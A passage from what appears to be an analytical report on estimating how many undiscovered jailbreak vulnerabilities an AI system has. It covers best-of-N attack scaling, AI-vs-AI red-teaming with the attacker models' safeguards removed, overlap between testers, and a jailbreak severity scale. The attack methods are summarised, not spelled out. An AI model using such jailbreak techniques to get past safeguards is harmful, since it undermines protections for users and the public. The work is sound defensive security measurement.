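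Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Pal and colleagues calculated them by using each situation's share of the data as its probability. This gives unseen situations a probability of zero, so the figures leave out the probability that the Good–Turing estimate would supply. They also depend on how finely the situations were divided, since narrower categories have fewer examples each.

### Repeated attempts at the same request

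An attacker whose request fails can try again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied how the risk grows with the number of attempts. They used 159 harmful requests, three automated attack methods and two older models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

Their model gives each request its own chance of success per attempt, drawn from a beta distribution, a family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that fail on all N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a very low chance of success. Suppose 40% of requests fail on all of 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The share that fails on all of 1,000 attempts would be 40% × (100/1,000)^0.3, or about 20%. If every request had the same chance of success, that share would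 be 0.4^10, or about 0.01%.

This method used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its error was larger because it assigned zero chance of success to any request that had not succeeded in 100 attempts.

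Feng and colleagues also found that which attack is more dangerous can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a specially trained attack model succeeded more often on the first attempt than randomly altering the letters of a request, but the random alterations had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A red team that tried each attack only once would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

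Assuming a beta distribution lets the prediction extend ten times beyond the data, much further than the Good–Toulmin formula could. Feng and colleagues checked the prediction by making the 1,000 attempts. But they counted successful requests, which could all come from one jailbreak, so their method does not estimate how often attackers would find new vulnerabilities.

The definition of success also matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests appeared to work 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model judged the answers. False successes would distort a Good–Turing estimate too, by adding to f1.

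### Testers and attackers

All estimates of new finds describe what would happen if the same kind of testing continued. Böhme notes that results from fuzzing apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, a missing mass of 1% means 1% of the red team's next reports would be new, but attackers may have different skills, tools and goals.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas avoid this problem by using reports from ordinary people who try software before its release. If those people resemble later users, f1/S estimates the share of users who will meet an unknown defect. This works less well for jailbreaks because attackers look for weaknesses deliberately, while most users run into defects by accident. An attacker who succeeds can also publish the method for others to use.

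A limited correction is possible if no hidden vulnerability makes up more than, say, five times as large a share of attackers' reports as of testers' reports. The attackers' missing mass is then at most five times the testers', so an estimate of 1% for testers would imply no more than about 5% for attackers. But no such multiple exists for a vulnerability that attackers can find and testers could never have found.

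Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how an attacker's ability affects its success. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four methods that imitate human red-teamers. They first removed the attackers' safeguards so that they would not refuse. Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

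Against a target that scores 62%, the curve they fitted across most of the targets gives success rates of about 9% for an attacker that scores 40%, 31% for one that scores 62% and 73% for one that scores 82%. These are shares of 50 harmful requests, not counts of vulnerabilities, but they suggest that an estimate of the missing mass from a weak red team could be far too low for a strong attacker. The estimate could also go out of date even if the system doesn't change, because attackers can switch to a better model as soon as one is released.

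Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their general ability scores would predict, possibly because of heavier safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that four attack methods do not cover everything a human might try, and that a model trained specifically to attack could be more dangerous than its test score suggests.

Human testing of Claude Fable 5 shows the same problem. The bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, so an estimate based only on its results would have given little warning of the UK AI Security Institute's quick progress towards one.

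### Severity

The missing mass gives the same weight to a jailbreak that produces rude jokes as to one that helps with a cyberattack. Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of each situation by a weight for how serious its consequences are. In their illustration for wearable sensors, a fall has a weight of 1.0 and walking 0.2.

The Good–Turing estimate can include weights in the same way. The analyst adds up the weights of the vulnerabilities with exactly one report, instead of counting them, and divides by S. The derivation is the same except that each term in the sum is multiplied by that vulnerability's weight. An analyst can also give serious vulnerabilities a weight of one and all others a weight of zero. If 2 of the 22 vulnerabilities with one report were serious, the estimated chance that the next report would describe a new serious one would be 2/67, or 3%.

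Weighting makes the estimate more relevant but less precise, because it then rests on only two vulnerabilities. An observed count of two is compatible, at the 95% level, with an expected count of about 0.2 to 7.2, so the chance could be anywhere from 0.4% to 11%. If testers had found no serious vulnerabilities, the estimate would be zero, but 67 reports without one would still be compatible with a chance of about 4% that the next report describes one.

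## The case that an AI system has no fixed number of vulnerabilities

Every estimate of a hidden total assumes that the system has a definite number of vulnerabilities. Some security researchers doubt this. One objection is that the total depends on an arbitrary choice of what to count and changes too often to be worth estimating. Another is that there are so many vulnerabilities that finding a few more makes no difference.

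### The choice of unit

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,212 human-written jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a public set of tests for language models. Each prompt wraps one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 reusable templates. Suppose a model complied with all 1,212 prompts. It would have 1,212 vulnerabilities if we counted prompts, 300 if we counted harmful requests, and 91 if we counted techniques. Counting root causes would give only one if all the templates exploited the same gap in the model's safety training. A universal jailbreak that unlocked all 300 requests would be one vulnerability or 300, depending on whether we counted jailbreaks or requests.

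If each successful attack prompt counts as a separate vulnerability, the count has no practical limit. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10^500 different prompts of 100 fragments each, and small changes to a successful attack prompt often produce another.

In conventional software, the number of vulnerabilities can be small or infinite depending on the unit counted. In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) present a program that starts with eleven standard flaws. Each time it runs, it writes a new module with five more, so it has 11 + 5k flaws after k runs. They argue that each flaw would qualify for its own entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because the catalogue's rules treat flaws in separate components as distinct. They also consider the objection that all flaws of one type share a root cause.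 A count by type would stay at eleven however often the program ran, because the modules' five types are all among the original eleven. A program designed to produce flaws is weak evidence about ordinary software, and weaker still about language models, although Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos believe their proof resolves whether vulnerabilities are plentiful or scarce.

Changing what counts as one vulnerability can alter the estimated hidden number by more than it alters the known one. In the earlier file of 67 reports and 40 vulnerabilities, 22 vulnerabilities had one report (f1) and 11 had two (f2). Suppose a second analyst defines a technique more broadly, so that 12 of the 22 single reports form six pairs. The file now has 34 vulnerabilities, 10 with one report and 17 with two. The average number of reports per vulnerability rises from 1.68 to 1.97, λ rises from 1.14 to 1.55, and the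 truncated Poisson estimate of the hidden number falls from 19 to 9. Chao's minimum falls further, from 22 to 10²/(2 × 17), or about 3, because merging two single reports lowers f1 and raises f2.

The table adds two extreme rules. One treats every report as a separate vulnerability because each used a different prompt, and the other attributes all 67 reports to one root cause.

| Rule | Known | Hidden, truncated Poisson | Hidden, Chao's minimum |
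|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt is distinct | 67 | infinite | 2,211 |
| Narrow definition of a technique | 40 | 19 | 22 |
| Broad definition of a technique | 34 | 9 | 3 |
| One root cause | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The analysts' estimates range from zero to infinity, even though they agree on what every tester did and none of them made a matching error. The Good–Turing estimate also changes, from 33% under the narrow definition of a technique to 15% under the broad one.

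### Errors in judging success

Red-teamers also need a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge's verdicts from the success criteria that testers care about. They call these criteria an "oracle" because testers generally cannot consult them directly, and they describe judges as often highly imperfect substitutes. A criterion can also be precise and easy to judge but irrelevant to safety, such as one that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure.

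Chouldechova and colleagues write about attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. A count of vulnerabilities also depends on the judge's verdicts, and wrong verdicts affect it in different ways.

False successes, like other false reports, make the estimate too high. If five of the 22 single reports in the 40-vulnerability file were false, removing them would lower the truncated Poisson estimate from 19 to 14 and Chao's minimum from 22 to 13.

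If a judge randomly misses one successful attack in five, every vulnerability's λ falls by a fifth. The counts are still Poisson, so the estimate is less precise but not biased. Missing every success of one kind, such as answers in a language the judge handles badly, does more harm because those vulnerabilities are never recorded and the estimate leaves them out.

Having people check the verdicts helps, but people also disagree. Two members of Chang and colleagues' team separately labelled 1,200 responses as refusals or not. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

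### Patches, retraining and new tools

The estimates also require a closed population, but developers keep changing their systems. Patches remove vulnerabilities, retraining can remove some and add others, and connecting a model to a new tool, such as a web browser, gives attackers new ways to attack it.

The number of vulnerabilities in an AI system can change without any change to the system itself. Spring (2023) points out in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that a vulnerability is a way to violate a security policy, and that policies differ between organisations and change over time. For example, a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks has a vulnerability if its owner meant it only for local use, but not if its owner meant it for everyone. Similarly, if an AI developer forbids another kind of request, every way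 of getting the model to answer such a request becomes a vulnerability.

Chang and colleagues tested how far vulnerabilities carry over from one language model to another. A language model is first trained on a huge body of text, called pretraining, and then trained in how to behave, including what to refuse, called post-training. A number called a seed determines the random choices in each stage. The researchers did three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text, then gave every resulting model the same post-training with two different seeds, producing 150 models with about a billion parameters each. They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. They then measured how closely these rates agreed between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

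| What differed between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining and post-training seeds | 0.811 |
| Pretraining text and seeds | 0.779 |

Most of the drop in correlation came from repeating the pretraining, even on the same text. This held for all 25 collections of text, and repeating the pretraining lowered the correlation by a similar amount in smaller models. On the HarmBench prompts, the template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, compared with 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same text.

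An estimate from one version is therefore a poor guide to a newly pretrained version, even if the developer changed nothing on purpose. The estimate is more likely to carry over to an update of the same pretrained model. But the post-training seed changed only the order of the examples, whereas a developer who retrains a model to block a jailbreak would also change the examples. The models' overall failure rates also varied. The pretraining text accounted for 49% of that variation, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%.

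Many weaknesses did carry over between models. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model pretrained separately on the same text. Chang and colleagues also used small models with no separate classifiers, and counted any failure to refuse as a success. They tested only known prompts, so their results do not measure how much the number of hidden vulnerabilities changes.

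An analyst who ignores such changes and combines reports from two versions can easily overestimate what remains. Suppose each version has 100 vulnerabilities, 50 of which are in both, and testers file an average of 0.5 reports of each vulnerability in each version. The combined file would contain 100 reports of about 71 vulnerabilities, and the truncated Poisson model would estimate that 66 more were unreported. But only about 49 unreported vulnerabilities would be in the current version, because the others existed only in the old one.

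### Sparse or dense vulnerabilities

Researchers who dispute whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense have tried to measure whether fixes use up the supply. If they do, discoveries should become rarer as a software release ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla fitted trend lines to discoveries in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 known vulnerabilities and Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51, and found no statistically significant decline in any of them. Among vulnerabilities grouped by the year programmers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

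Analysing all the vulnerabilities together, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would make the projected number of vulnerabilities effectively infinite. But this does not show that there was no decline, because the samples were small and Rescorla could not measure how hard people were looking. If more people were searching over time, the rate of discovery could have stayed constant even as the supply of vulnerabilities shrank.

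Ecologists use similar logic when they estimate a population by removing the animals they catch. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) gives an example in which a first hunt removes 78 frogs from a pond and a second hunt of the same length removes 57. The catch fell by 27%, so the first hunt presumably removed 27% of the frogs, which implies that there were about 290 to begin with. If the second hunt had also caught 78, the estimate would be infinite. Geer suggested treating each software patch as a removal. A steady stream of patches would then imply that flaws are too dense for removals to make a difference.

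Ozment repeated Rescorla's test with better data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Ozment searched the source code history of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, to find when each vulnerability appeared and when it was fixed. Testers found 39 vulnerabilities in version 2.2 in the 30 months after its release. Two of the models Ozment tried fitted acceptably, giving estimates of about 4 and 11 remaining vulnerabilities. Ozment acknowledged that a model without any decline in the discovery rate might fit too. The model that gave 11 also gave an estimate of 15 new faults introduced by every 100 fixes.

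Later studies with more data still found a decline. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, followed OpenBSD for 7.5 years and found that people reported vulnerabilities in the original code less often over time, though that code still contained 62% of all reported vulnerabilities. Ozment later noted that the decline started later and was slower than the earlier paper had predicted. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both became more secure with time.

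These studies are good evidence that people can use up the vulnerabilities that current methods find easily, but weaker evidence about what a new method would find. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD in 2026. In Firefox, an earlier Claude model had led to 22 security fixes, and Mythos Preview then led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release.

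*The zero-days are numbered*, a post by Firefox's developer, Mozilla, nevertheless argued that "the defects are finite" and that it would soon be possible to find them all. Its reasons were that people can understand Firefox's modular design and that an excellent human researcher could have found everything the model did. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reported more vulnerabilities found by a different model.

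The frog formula can't give a useful estimate from the counts of 271 and 81, because the searches used different models and probably different amounts of effort, and Firefox's code changed in between. It would give a total of 387 vulnerabilities, with 35 still hidden. Still, finding 81 more is compatible with a finite number of vulnerabilities. Mozilla's argument is harder to apply to a language model, because no engineer designed its internal workings as modules that people can check one at a time.

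### How often people find the same vulnerability

Rescorla expected two people to find the same vulnerability only rarely, as they should if vulnerabilities are dense and people find them at random. Ozment tested this with Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outside reporters for 182 vulnerabilities. At least 14 of these, or 7.7%, had two or three independent reporters. The 7.7% figure is probably an underestimate, because a second person had to report the vulnerability before Microsoft patched it, usually within three months.

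Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study for RAND, a research organisation, found much less overlap. They studied a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) gives an average life of 6.9 years before a flaw became public and a rediscovery rate of 5.7% per year. CyberScoop reported a rate of 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. The 90-day figure is about a ninth of Ozment's for a roughly similar period.

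The two studies looked at different kinds of vulnerability. Ozment's covered ones that people had chosen to report, while RAND's came from a private collection, whose owners have good reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also cautions that the RAND collection was small and possibly unusual.

A low rediscovery rate does not by itself imply a large total. Suppose that other people found 100 vulnerabilities in the same software in a year, including 5.7% of those in the collection. If all vulnerabilities were equally easy to find, the 100 would also be 5.7% of the total, which would be about 1,750. If the other people found only ten, at the same rediscovery rate, the total would be about 175. If the collection consisted of unusually obscure flaws, both figures would be too high.

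Rediscovery also depends on how many people are looking. According to Willy Tarreau, a software developer quoted in Willison (2026), reports to the Linux kernel's security mailing list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in 2026. Duplicates, which had never happened before, began to arrive daily. The number of possible pairs of reports grows with the square of the number of reports, so twenty times as many reports should produce about 400 times as many duplicates, even if the number of flaws has not changed. Duplicates could increase further if the people looking use similar AI tools.

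### Spring's argument for an unlimited supply

Spring argues from the theory of computation that there are always more vulnerabilities to find. No general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A procedure that could classify every possible state of any program as secure or vulnerable would have to determine which states the program could reach. That would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

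Spring argues that the finite memory of real computers makes no practical difference. A program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states, far too many to check. A program with an internet connection can also exchange data with the outside world indefinitely. Spring concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are effectively unlimited, and recommends concentrating on patching quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks.

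This is a strong argument against claims to have found every vulnerability, but a weaker one against estimates of how many there are. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake without listing every fish. Similarly, a program might have only three vulnerabilities even though no general procedure could prove it. A huge number of states does not imply a huge number of vulnerabilities either, because one vulnerability can cover many states, as Spring accepts.

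Spring's objection to that last comparison is more practical. In fuzzing, it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the discoveries are not statistically independent. These are problems with the matching rule and the testing, and an analyst can reduce them, but no test design would remove the halting problem.

### Counting within stated limits

Defenders of the estimate can reply that a total needs only a clear definition, and that different definitions should give different totals. Even Rescorla, who doubted that the supply of vulnerabilities was shrinking, assumed that each release had a fixed number when it shipped. An AI developer could similarly define the total for one frozen version of a system, including its model, classifiers, standing instructions and tools. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend this kind of precision for success rates, with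 testers specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from, and the conditions of the attack, such as the resources and information they have.

The developer also needs a rule for merging reports. A common rule in software is to merge two reports if a single fix would eliminate both. Spring objects that people can also disagree about whether changes to several lines of code are one fix or two. With an AI system, the developer could block one technique in a test copy and check whether the other still works. The result would depend on how broad the block was, so the rule would have to specify its breadth.

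A limit on the amount of testing solves the problem of an infinite total. Suppose a system has infinitely many vulnerabilities, and that vulnerability i has an average of λ_i reports from a given amount of testing. The chance that testers find it is 1 − e^(−λ_i), which is never more than λ_i. Adding these up gives

expected number found = Σ (1 − e^(−λ_i)) ≤ Σ λ_i = expected number of reports.

Testers can file only a finite number of reports in a limited time, so they can expect to find only a finite number of vulnerabilities.

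The same reasoning gives a maximum for the number of vulnerabilities that are reasonably easy to find. A 10% chance of discovery corresponds to λ = 0.105. If a team's expected number of reports is 67, at most 67/0.105, or about 640, vulnerabilities can each have at least that chance. Allowing for random variation in the number of reports raises the limit to about 800. This is too high to be much help in deciding on a release, but it is finite and does not depend on all vulnerabilities being equally easy to find.

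Counting only the vulnerabilities that could be found with a stated amount of effort also fits how people use these counts. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that vulnerabilities are infinite, then cite estimates that attackers exploit only about 3% to 6% of published software vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities that matter most to a developer are the ones attackers could find and use in the time they have.

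These definitions make the estimate meaningful but narrow its scope. A developer who updates classifiers every week may not finish analysing a frozen version until it is out of use. The estimate then describes the risk from the current system only if someone can show that the changes were small.

### A draft scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It developed the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's aim was to let developers and governments describe jailbreaks in consistent terms. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An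 assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If the score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the assessment stops there.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
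- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is worse in combination with others. In the second case, a count of separate jailbreaks would understate the danger.

Discoverability is the axis most closely related to λ, but it does not measure how hard a jailbreak was to find. A public jailbreak gets the full score even if it took months to find, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore change its score overnight. Also, an assessor can only score jailbreaks that someone has found.

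Several of these distinctions would help an analyst decide what to count, for example by including only jailbreaks at CJS-3 or above. But the draft has no rule for deciding when two techniques are the same, and the analyst would need one to choose between 19 and 9 hidden vulnerabilities for the 40-vulnerability file. The analyst would also have to record the date, because a jailbreak's rating can change. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have provided a real capability gain. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

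## Whether red-teamers find things independently

Every estimate based on the overlap between testers' findings assumes that the testers find vulnerabilities independently. Red-teamers often don't, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

### Two teams and their overlap

Suppose a system has 100 equally difficult vulnerabilities and two teams each find 40. If the teams work independently, the second team should find 40% of the first team's 40, so 16 vulnerabilities should appear on both lists. An analyst who doesn't know the total can work backwards. The second team found 16 of the first team's 40, so it presumably found 40% of everything, and the total is 40/0.4 = 100. In general,

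total ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) / overlap.

If both teams start from the same list of techniques, the overlap might be 28 instead of 16, and the estimate would be 57. If they divide the topics between them, the overlap might be 8, and the estimate would be 200.

| Overlap | Found by either team | Actually hidden | Estimated total | Estimated hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 36 | 100 | 36 |
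| 28 | 52 | 48 | 57 | 5 |
| 8 | 72 | 28 | 200 | 128 |

When teams share methods, they find fewer vulnerabilities between them, and the large overlap in their findings makes the analyst think that hardly any remain. When they divide up the work, fewer vulnerabilities stay hidden, but the small overlap makes the hidden number look much larger than it is. The truncated Poisson estimate errs in the same directions, because extra repeats raise λ, which lowers the estimated number of hidden vulnerabilities, and missing repeats do the opposite.

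The correlation between the teams' finds, ρ, measures the dependence. It is 0 if the teams are independent and 1 if they find exactly the same vulnerabilities. If the teams' chances of finding a given vulnerability are p₁ and p₂,

P(both find it) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for the chance that two language models accept the same false claim. It works equally well for finds and misses, because two teams' misses have the same correlation as their finds. In the table, an overlap of 28 corresponds to ρ = 0.5 and an overlap of 8 to ρ = −0.33.

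A given correlation lowers the estimate more when each team finds fewer vulnerabilities. With ρ = 0.2, the estimate is 77 if each team finds 40 of the 100 vulnerabilities, but only 36 if each finds 10. When each finds 10, the expected overlap is 1 if the teams are independent and 2.8 with the correlation.

The three counts are not enough to estimate ρ, because a large overlap could result from either a small total number of vulnerabilities or a high correlation. Even teams that never meet will overlap more than expected under independence if the same vulnerabilities are easy for both to find, so correlations measured in practice usually reflect both shared methods and unequal difficulty.

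### Public collections of jailbreaks

Many red-teamers learn from the same papers, code repositories and online forums. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 techniques for FAR.AI's leaderboard, mostly from such sources. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because developers tend to patch exact prompts that are widely circulated. Two teams that did this separately would have different prompts but many of the same techniques. If the analyst counts techniques, the teams' findings will overlap more than independent findings would, and the estimate of undiscovered vulnerabilities will be too low.

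Timm and colleagues compared two ways of searching their collection. A program assembled 1,000 random combinations of techniques, and experts assembled 500. The experts found many more universal jailbreaks, 385 against 63 on Grok 4.5 and 231 against 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both approaches tended to succeed most on the same models and subject areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across ten model-subject pairs. Timm and colleagues concluded that the experts were exploiting the same weak points more effectively rather than uncovering different ones.

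This is good evidence that expertise alone doesn't make a second search independent. It is weaker evidence about experts who bring their own ideas, since these experts had to use the same 67 techniques as the program. The comparison also uses average success rates in ten broad categories, so it doesn't measure how much the individual jailbreaks overlap.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much attacks from different sources overlap. Its automated red team succeeded on 75% of test cases with attacks devised by people and on 78% with attacks it proposed itself. If the two sets failed independently, both would fail on 0.25 × 0.22 = 5.5% of cases, and the combined success rate would be about 94%. The paper reports a combined rate of 82% in one place and 86% in another. Some cases were probably hard for any attack, and the combined system may not have tried every attack on every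 case, so shared ideas need not explain the whole gap.

### Testers built on language models

Automated red teams often use a language model to write the attacks. Two such teams may use the same model, or models trained on much of the same text. No one appears to have published the correlation between the jailbreaks that different models find, but several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

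*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If the same holds for red-teaming, better automated testers will be less independent.

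More recent studies had similar results. On exam questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. People with similar training are therefore not independent either, although forecasting errors are only a loose guide to red-teamers' behavior.

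Using models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for different-family pairs. In the two-team example, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the estimate from 65 to 72, still well below 100.

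Some of this agreement comes from questions that nearly every model gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by calculating how often two models would agree by chance, given their error rates and how often other models give matching wrong answers. Only agreement above that level suggests the two models have something in common. A developer with many testers could use a similar baseline to separate the vulnerabilities that everyone finds from those that only two similar testers find.

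Correlated testers can still be worth combining. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. A red team needs only one tester to find each vulnerability, so a varied group of models can search thoroughly even if the overlaps between their findings give a misleading estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain.

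### Coding agents and maintainers

The closest evidence about searching comes from software bugs. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had ten language models, working as coding agents, search the old code. The best configuration found 20.8% of the 2,457 bugs. Most of the agents' other findings also seemed to be real bugs. A panel of models confirmed 84% of a sample of them, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel.

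The agents' findings overlapped with each other far more than with the maintainers' fixes. Within a typical type of bug, one run of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with another run 6.3 times as much as with the fixes. Other models tended to find the same bugs as Luna. They found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that all nine Luna runs in this comparison had found, but only 5% of those that no Luna run had found. Random picks within each type of bug would have given 12% to 17%.

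The agents showed no preference for bugs that maintainers had fixed early. They probably would have if the explanation were that some bugs are easy for anyone to find. The mix of bug types also differed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes, while failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 7.7% and 18.0%, respectively.

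The two-team formula's estimate can change more than sevenfold with the choice of second team. A Luna run reported about 2,640 distinct findings, and another run repeated 57% of them, which gives a total of about 4,600. That is certainly too low, because ten runs together produced 7,472. If the maintainers are the second team, the first run's findings match only 7.6% of their fixes, and the estimate is about 35,000. This figure may be far too high, because agents and maintainers look for different things, and it also includes some false findings. Low rediscovery rates for software vulnerabilities could likewise come from specialisation among the people looking rather than from a large supply of vulnerabilities.

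More runs of the same agent did not solve the problem. Paina and colleagues fitted a truncated binomial model, in which every finding has the same chance of appearing in a run, to all ten Luna runs. It gave a total of 7,577 findings, which would leave only about 105 undiscovered. But the last five runs had added 1,783, and the model fitted the counts very badly. The model that did fit has a core of findings that appear in most runs and an unlimited supply of rare ones. By its formula, an eleventh run would add about 270 findings, more than twice the total remaining under the binomial model.

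The better model still treats the runs as independent. Nothing passes from one run to the next, but every run has the same strengths and blind spots. Repeated runs can therefore meet the independence assumption and still reveal little about what a different tester would find. The runs found ordinary code bugs, not jailbreaks, but a developer who repeats an automated red team would have the same problem.

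### Assigned topics and different methods

Red-team managers often give each tester a different topic to avoid duplicate work. In the extreme case, two teams each test a different half of a system with 100 vulnerabilities, and each finds 40 of the 50 in its half. No vulnerability is found twice, so the estimated total is infinite, although only 20 vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

Paina and colleagues' results show why managers divide the work anyway. A single agent session that searched a whole project found under 1% of the maintainers' bugs. Splitting the files among many sessions raised this roughly tenfold. But a single divided search produces hardly any duplicates, because sessions with different files rarely report the same bug. The overlaps above exist only because Paina and colleagues repeated the entire search.

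Giving each topic to a small group keeps some overlap, but the analyst then has to use the number of testers per group. Suppose the thirty testers behind the earlier file of 40 vulnerabilities had worked in groups of five, each with its own topic. No vulnerability could then have more than five reports, so the analyst should use the earlier binomial estimate for five testers, 11 hidden vulnerabilities, instead of 19.

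Different methods can reduce overlap even when nobody assigns topics. Panfilov and colleagues note that people often miss unnatural-looking inputs that automated attacks discover, while automated systems do not naturally produce some strategies that people invented. An estimate based on the overlap between a human team and an automated one could therefore be too high. But vulnerabilities that are easy for both to find would lower the estimate, so it could be too high or too low overall.

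### Testers who see earlier reports

Testers who read each other's reports may repeat an attack to confirm that it works, then file their own reports. Suppose a system has 100 vulnerabilities with λ = 0.5, and testers find about 39 of them. If half of those then receive one copied report each, the average number of reports per known vulnerability rises from 1.27 to 1.77. The truncated Poisson estimate of the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities falls to 15, although the true number is 61.

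Automated systems can also reuse their own results, and when they do, the attempts in one continuous campaign are not independent. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), red-teaming systems differ in what they keep for reuse, which may be successful prompts, archives of attacks, general strategies or memories. A system that returns to what worked before will produce too many repeats, and the estimate of undiscovered vulnerabilities will be too low. One that uses its archive to avoid ground it has already covered will produce too few, and the estimate will be too high.

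An earlier report can also lead testers to different vulnerabilities of a similar kind. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, a doctoral dissertation, describes three ways in which this happens, with examples from OpenBSD:

- Someone publicises a new type of vulnerability. After a public post in September 1999 showed that attackers could exploit a certain kind of text-formatting error, people reported nine such vulnerabilities within a year.
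- Someone draws attention to a new place to look. A program called CVS had no reported vulnerabilities for five years, then nine within a year.
- Someone builds a new tool. An automated test suite released in 2002 led to at least four vulnerabilities of at least two types.

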